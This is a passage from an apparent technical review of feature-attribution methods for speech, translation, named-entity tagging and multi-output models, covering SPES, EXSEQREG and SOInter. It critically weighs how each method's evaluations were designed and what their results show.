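For each sentence, Fucci and colleagues combined the scores for all output tokens, blanked out the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5%, and measured how much worse the output became. They used word error rate for recognition, where a larger area under the curve indicates a better explanation, and BLEU for translation, where a smaller area does. Bubble Noise, an older method, covers the spectrogram with noise except in random ellipses.

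| Method | Altered recordings | Recognition (higher is better) | English–German (lower is better) | English–Spanish (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble Noise | 1,000 | 65.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| SPES | 1,000 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Hiding single cells | 20,000 | 71.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| SPES | 20,000 | 92.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

SPES does better than Bubble Noise at either budget, but more than half of its lead in recognition at the larger budget comes from the extra queries. With only 1,000 altered recordings, much larger patches (20 to 60 per second) worked even better, scoring 79.7.

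Fucci and colleagues' results suggest that grouping spectrogram cells at all matters far more than having the patches follow the shapes in the spectrogram, though they call the latter crucial. In recognition, patches from a regular grid scored 90.7, only 1.8 points below the full method and 19 points above single cells. Replacing the KL divergence with the drop in the token's probability had a larger effect than switching to a grid, lowering the score to 87.4.

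The test favors SPES because it removes sound with the same replacement that SPES uses and Bubble Noise does not, and because Fucci and colleagues chose the settings of all three methods by their results on this measure. It also lacks a control that ignores the model, such as a map that ranks cells by loudness. Such a map could score well, since removing the loudest parts of a recording would ruin any transcript. Because the test combines the scores of a whole sentence, it can't show whether the map for one word is right. Conti and colleagues' later deletion tests do examine single words, but only for grammatical gender.

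No test removed the prefix tokens with the highest scores. Fucci and colleagues used the deletion test to choose how often to hide prefix tokens, but nine settings gave results between 94.42 and 94.50. The test removes only sound, so it could hardly have distinguished the settings.

### Agreement with phonetics

The maps mostly look as a phonetician would expect. Scores were significantly higher while the speaker was saying the explained word than at other times. For "so", they were high above 4,000 hertz, the range of the hiss in "s", and for "no" they peaked around 300 hertz, where the murmur of an "n" lies. The prefix scores also make linguistic sense. The token just before the explained one usually scored highest, but for a closing bracket it was often the opening bracket, and for the German "zu" it was often an earlier "um", with which "zu" forms an infinitive clause.

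Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, extended this comparison to vowels and two classes of consonants. They kept the top 3% of cells and checked whether these included the frequencies known to distinguish each sound. The first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract, are the important ones for vowels. The top cells included the first formant in 71% of cases for men and 65% for women, and the second in 74% and 72%. They included the fourth formant, which matters less to listeners, in only 29% of cases for both. The top cells included the strongest frequency in 49% to 76% of cases for "s", "sh" and similar sounds, but in only 8% to 29% for "f", "v" and the two "th" sounds.

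They conclude that the model relies on much the same cues as human listeners. But the energy is also concentrated in formants and hisses, so setting them to the average changes the input more than hiding a weaker region would. A map of energy alone might therefore match phonetics quite well. They also analysed only the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that the model transcribed without error, which leaves out the cases where a user would most want an explanation.

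*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* used Conti and colleagues' version of SPES to study how models choose the gender of words that refer to the speaker when the voice is the only clue. One translation model got 77% to 81% of feminine forms right, depending on the language, while models with a different encoder got 39% to 50%. In the better model, high attribution scores fell on first-person pronouns such as "I" and were spread over many frequencies rather than concentrated in pitch. The paper infers that this model uses the pronoun to connect the gendered word with the speaker's voice.

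The paper's other evidence doesn't depend on attribution. Of the 197 feminine forms that the better model produced in Spanish, 173 were the rarer form of that word in the training data, so the model was not just copying each word's usual gender.

Attributions may be unstable when cues are spread over a whole recording. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a speech model with nine random seeds on each of three tasks, which were recognizing the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the content of a spoken command. Every fine-tuned model was at least 99% accurate. They compared the highest-scoring 20% of positions between seeds. When LIME hid 10-millisecond pieces, the overlap was usually barely above that of shuffled scores. Hiding whole words raised the overlap considerably, but only for the commands.

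Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, as with any retrained models, and repeated runs on a single model would have been a useful control. Shen and colleagues think that such small pieces are so redundant that hiding them has no clear effect, which is a good reason to use larger units.

### Reducing a label sequence to a probability

Named-entity recognition finds names in a text and labels them as people, places and so on. The Turkish "Ali Sami Yen Stadyumu'nda" ("at the Ali Sami Yen Stadium") is one location of four words, so a tagger should label the words as the beginning, inside, inside and end of a location. LIME needs a single probability, but with three types of entity, each word has 13 possible labels and the four words have $13^4 = 28{,}561$ possible label sequences.

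Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020), in *EXSEQREG*, obtain one by fixing which words make up the name. They keep only the sequences that treat these words as one entity of some type, or as no entity at all. For each remaining label $k$, they add up the tagger's scores along its sequence to get $s_k$, and convert the totals into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{k'}}}.$$

This makes it possible to ask why the tagger labeled a name as a location rather than a person, but it can't explain why the tagger started the name where it did or why it missed a name entirely.

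Their units are grammatical tags, such as "plural" or "genitive case". Turkish and Finnish use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, and this tagger's input includes the possible grammatical analyses of every word. The method removes one tag at a time from all the words in the name, because when a case ending occurs on several words, removing it from only one could hide its effect.

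Although Güngör and colleagues describe the method as an extension of LIME, it is closer to leave-one-out. A regression turns the changes in probability into scores, coding a tag as 1 if it is present, −1 if the method removed it, and 0 if it was never there. Write $\Delta_j$ for the change when tag $j$ goes. Solving their regression for a name with $m$ tags gives

$$e_j = -\tfrac25\,\Delta_j + \frac{2m-1}{5(m^2-3m+5)}\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

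The scores rank tags in the same order as leave-one-out, but the second term shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose a name has two tags, and removing the first changes nothing while removing the second lowers the probability by 0.5. The scores are then −0.1 and 0.1, so the irrelevant tag appears to matter as much as the other one, in the opposite direction. If only one of ten tags matters, it scores about 0.175 and the rest score about −0.025. Plain leave-one-out would avoid this problem.

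The results for whole collections of text look sensible. In Finnish, the tags with the highest average scores for locations included the case endings that mean "in", "into", "out of" and "at". In Turkish, a possessive ending ranked second of 181 tags for locations and fourth for organizations, but 169th for people. This ending is common in the names of places and institutions (as in "Stadyumu") and doesn't occur in personal names.

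A rare Turkish tag called "Almost" ranked fourth for locations, although it hardly ever belongs to the correct analysis of a word. Güngör and colleagues suggest that removing it makes the tagger more likely to choose a wrong analysis, in which case the score reflects a side effect of the removal.

Their checks don't settle whether the scores are faithful, because neither involves the tagger's behaviour. The first compared the important Finnish tags with rules that linguists had written for another tagger, so it measures agreement with experts. The F1 score was 43% overall, ranging from 74% for locations to 18% for times. The second compared the top ten tags for each type with the ten most informative about that type in the data, and the lists shared three to seven tags.

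Finally, they removed single tags from the Finnish data and retrained the tagger. They expected the loss of either of the two top tags for locations to do more harm than the loss of a mid-ranked tag. On average it did less harm, by 1.3 and 1.1 points of F1. They suggest that other tags, which usually occur with the top ones, made up for the loss. The result is weak evidence about the original tagger, since a retrained one can learn to use other cues. Removing several top tags at once from the original tagger's input would have been a more direct test.

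### An explainer that considers the other outputs

Some models predict many related outputs at once, such as all the subject tags of an article or a label for every pixel of an image. Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022), in *SOInter*, argue that an explanation of one output should take the others into account. They train a network to select the $k$ input features that matter most for a chosen target output.

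A good selection should leave the target unchanged when all other features are set to zero. The black box provides no gradients for improving the explainer, so a second network, the energy function $E(x, y)$, imitates the black box. It learns to give low values to input-output pairs that the black box would produce and higher values to other pairs.

Let $\tilde x$ be the input with only the selected features, $\tilde y$ the black box's output for it, and $y_t$ the target's original value. The explainer's penalty is

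$$\max\big\{0,\; E(\tilde x, [y_t, \tilde y_{-t}]) - E(\tilde x, \tilde y) + m\big\},$$

where $[y_t, \tilde y_{-t}]$ is the new output with the target's original value put back in, and $m$ is a constant margin. If the target has not changed, the two energies are equal and there is nothing to correct. If it has changed, the penalty depends on how badly the old value fits the reduced input and the other new outputs. Suppose a classifier nearly always assigns the tags "biology" and "molecular" together. Putting "molecular" back into an output that has lost "biology" will then cost a lot of energy, so the explainer learns to keep words that support both. Training alternates between improving the explainer, querying the black box on the reduced inputs, and correcting the energy function.

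LIME and Kernel SHAP do account for the links between outputs in one sense, although Seyyedsalehi and colleagues say that they ignore them. If a word affects "molecular" only through "biology", removing that word and rerunning the whole black box still changes "molecular", and both methods record the change. This is the total effect discussed earlier for translation. Seyyedsalehi and colleagues also offer an inequality to show that the other outputs carry extra information about the black box. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that their penalty uses that information well.

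Their main test used artificial data with 5 to 20 inputs, of which only the first four affected the outputs. In one version, the two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the combination of zeros and ones that minimizes

$$(x_1y_1 + x_4)(1-y_2) + \big(x_2(1-y_1) + x_3\big)y_2.$$

Over five runs, SOInter generally selected the four inputs more accurately than LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X. L2X also trains a selector, but it accounts only for the target output.

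However, the answer key is wrong for many individual inputs. If $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ positive, $y_1$ is 1 for every possible value of $x_3$ and $x_4$, and if the signs are reversed, it is always 0. These two cases make up half of the data, and a local explanation that correctly left out $x_3$ and $x_4$ in them would score lower. This may favour SOInter and L2X, which learn from the whole dataset, over LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explain one input at a time.

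L2X is therefore the fairest baseline, but it differs from SOInter in more than its treatment of the other outputs. The paper doesn't include the decisive comparison, which would be between SOInter and a copy whose energy function uses no output except the target. In the artificial test and both tests on real data, the black-box models were also energy networks of the same kind as the one SOInter trains to imitate them. SOInter may gain from considering dependence among outputs, but these tests don't establish that.

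The tests on real data did not include rival methods. For a classifier that assigns 159 tags to texts, the words selected for "games" included "game", "video" and "teachers", but those for "ontology" included "fish". The F1 score was 0.261 with 150 selected features and 0.057 with 150 random ones, so the selection is clearly better than chance. In small pictures of horses, the pixels selected for a target pixel lay close to it, as expected.

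ESCI, the method by Rezaee and colleagues described earlier, also relies on an energy function, but it explains one response sentence at a time, so it doesn't settle the question about output dependence either.

### Which difficulties belong to text

All three methods still require a choice about how to treat the other outputs. SPES holds the earlier tokens fixed and measures direct effects, Güngör and colleagues fix the boundaries of the name, and SOInter lets every output change. All three also need a baseline, and even a baseline of zero can mean different things. Zero is the average energy in SPES's spectrograms and the average of each input in SOInter's artificial data, while in SOInter's text classifier it is most naturally read as the absence of a word.

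Rephrasing is a problem only when the output is free text. A tagger returns one label per word and an image segmentation model returns one per pixel, so an experimenter can always find the corresponding label after altering the input.

Replacements are easier to find for text than for speech. "He" is an obvious substitute for "She", but a patch of sound has no such counterpart, and changing one patch doesn't turn a woman's voice into a man's. The same sentence spoken by someone else would be a closer equivalent. The recordings that Fucci and colleagues used for their phonetic comparison already have seven speakers reading each sentence.
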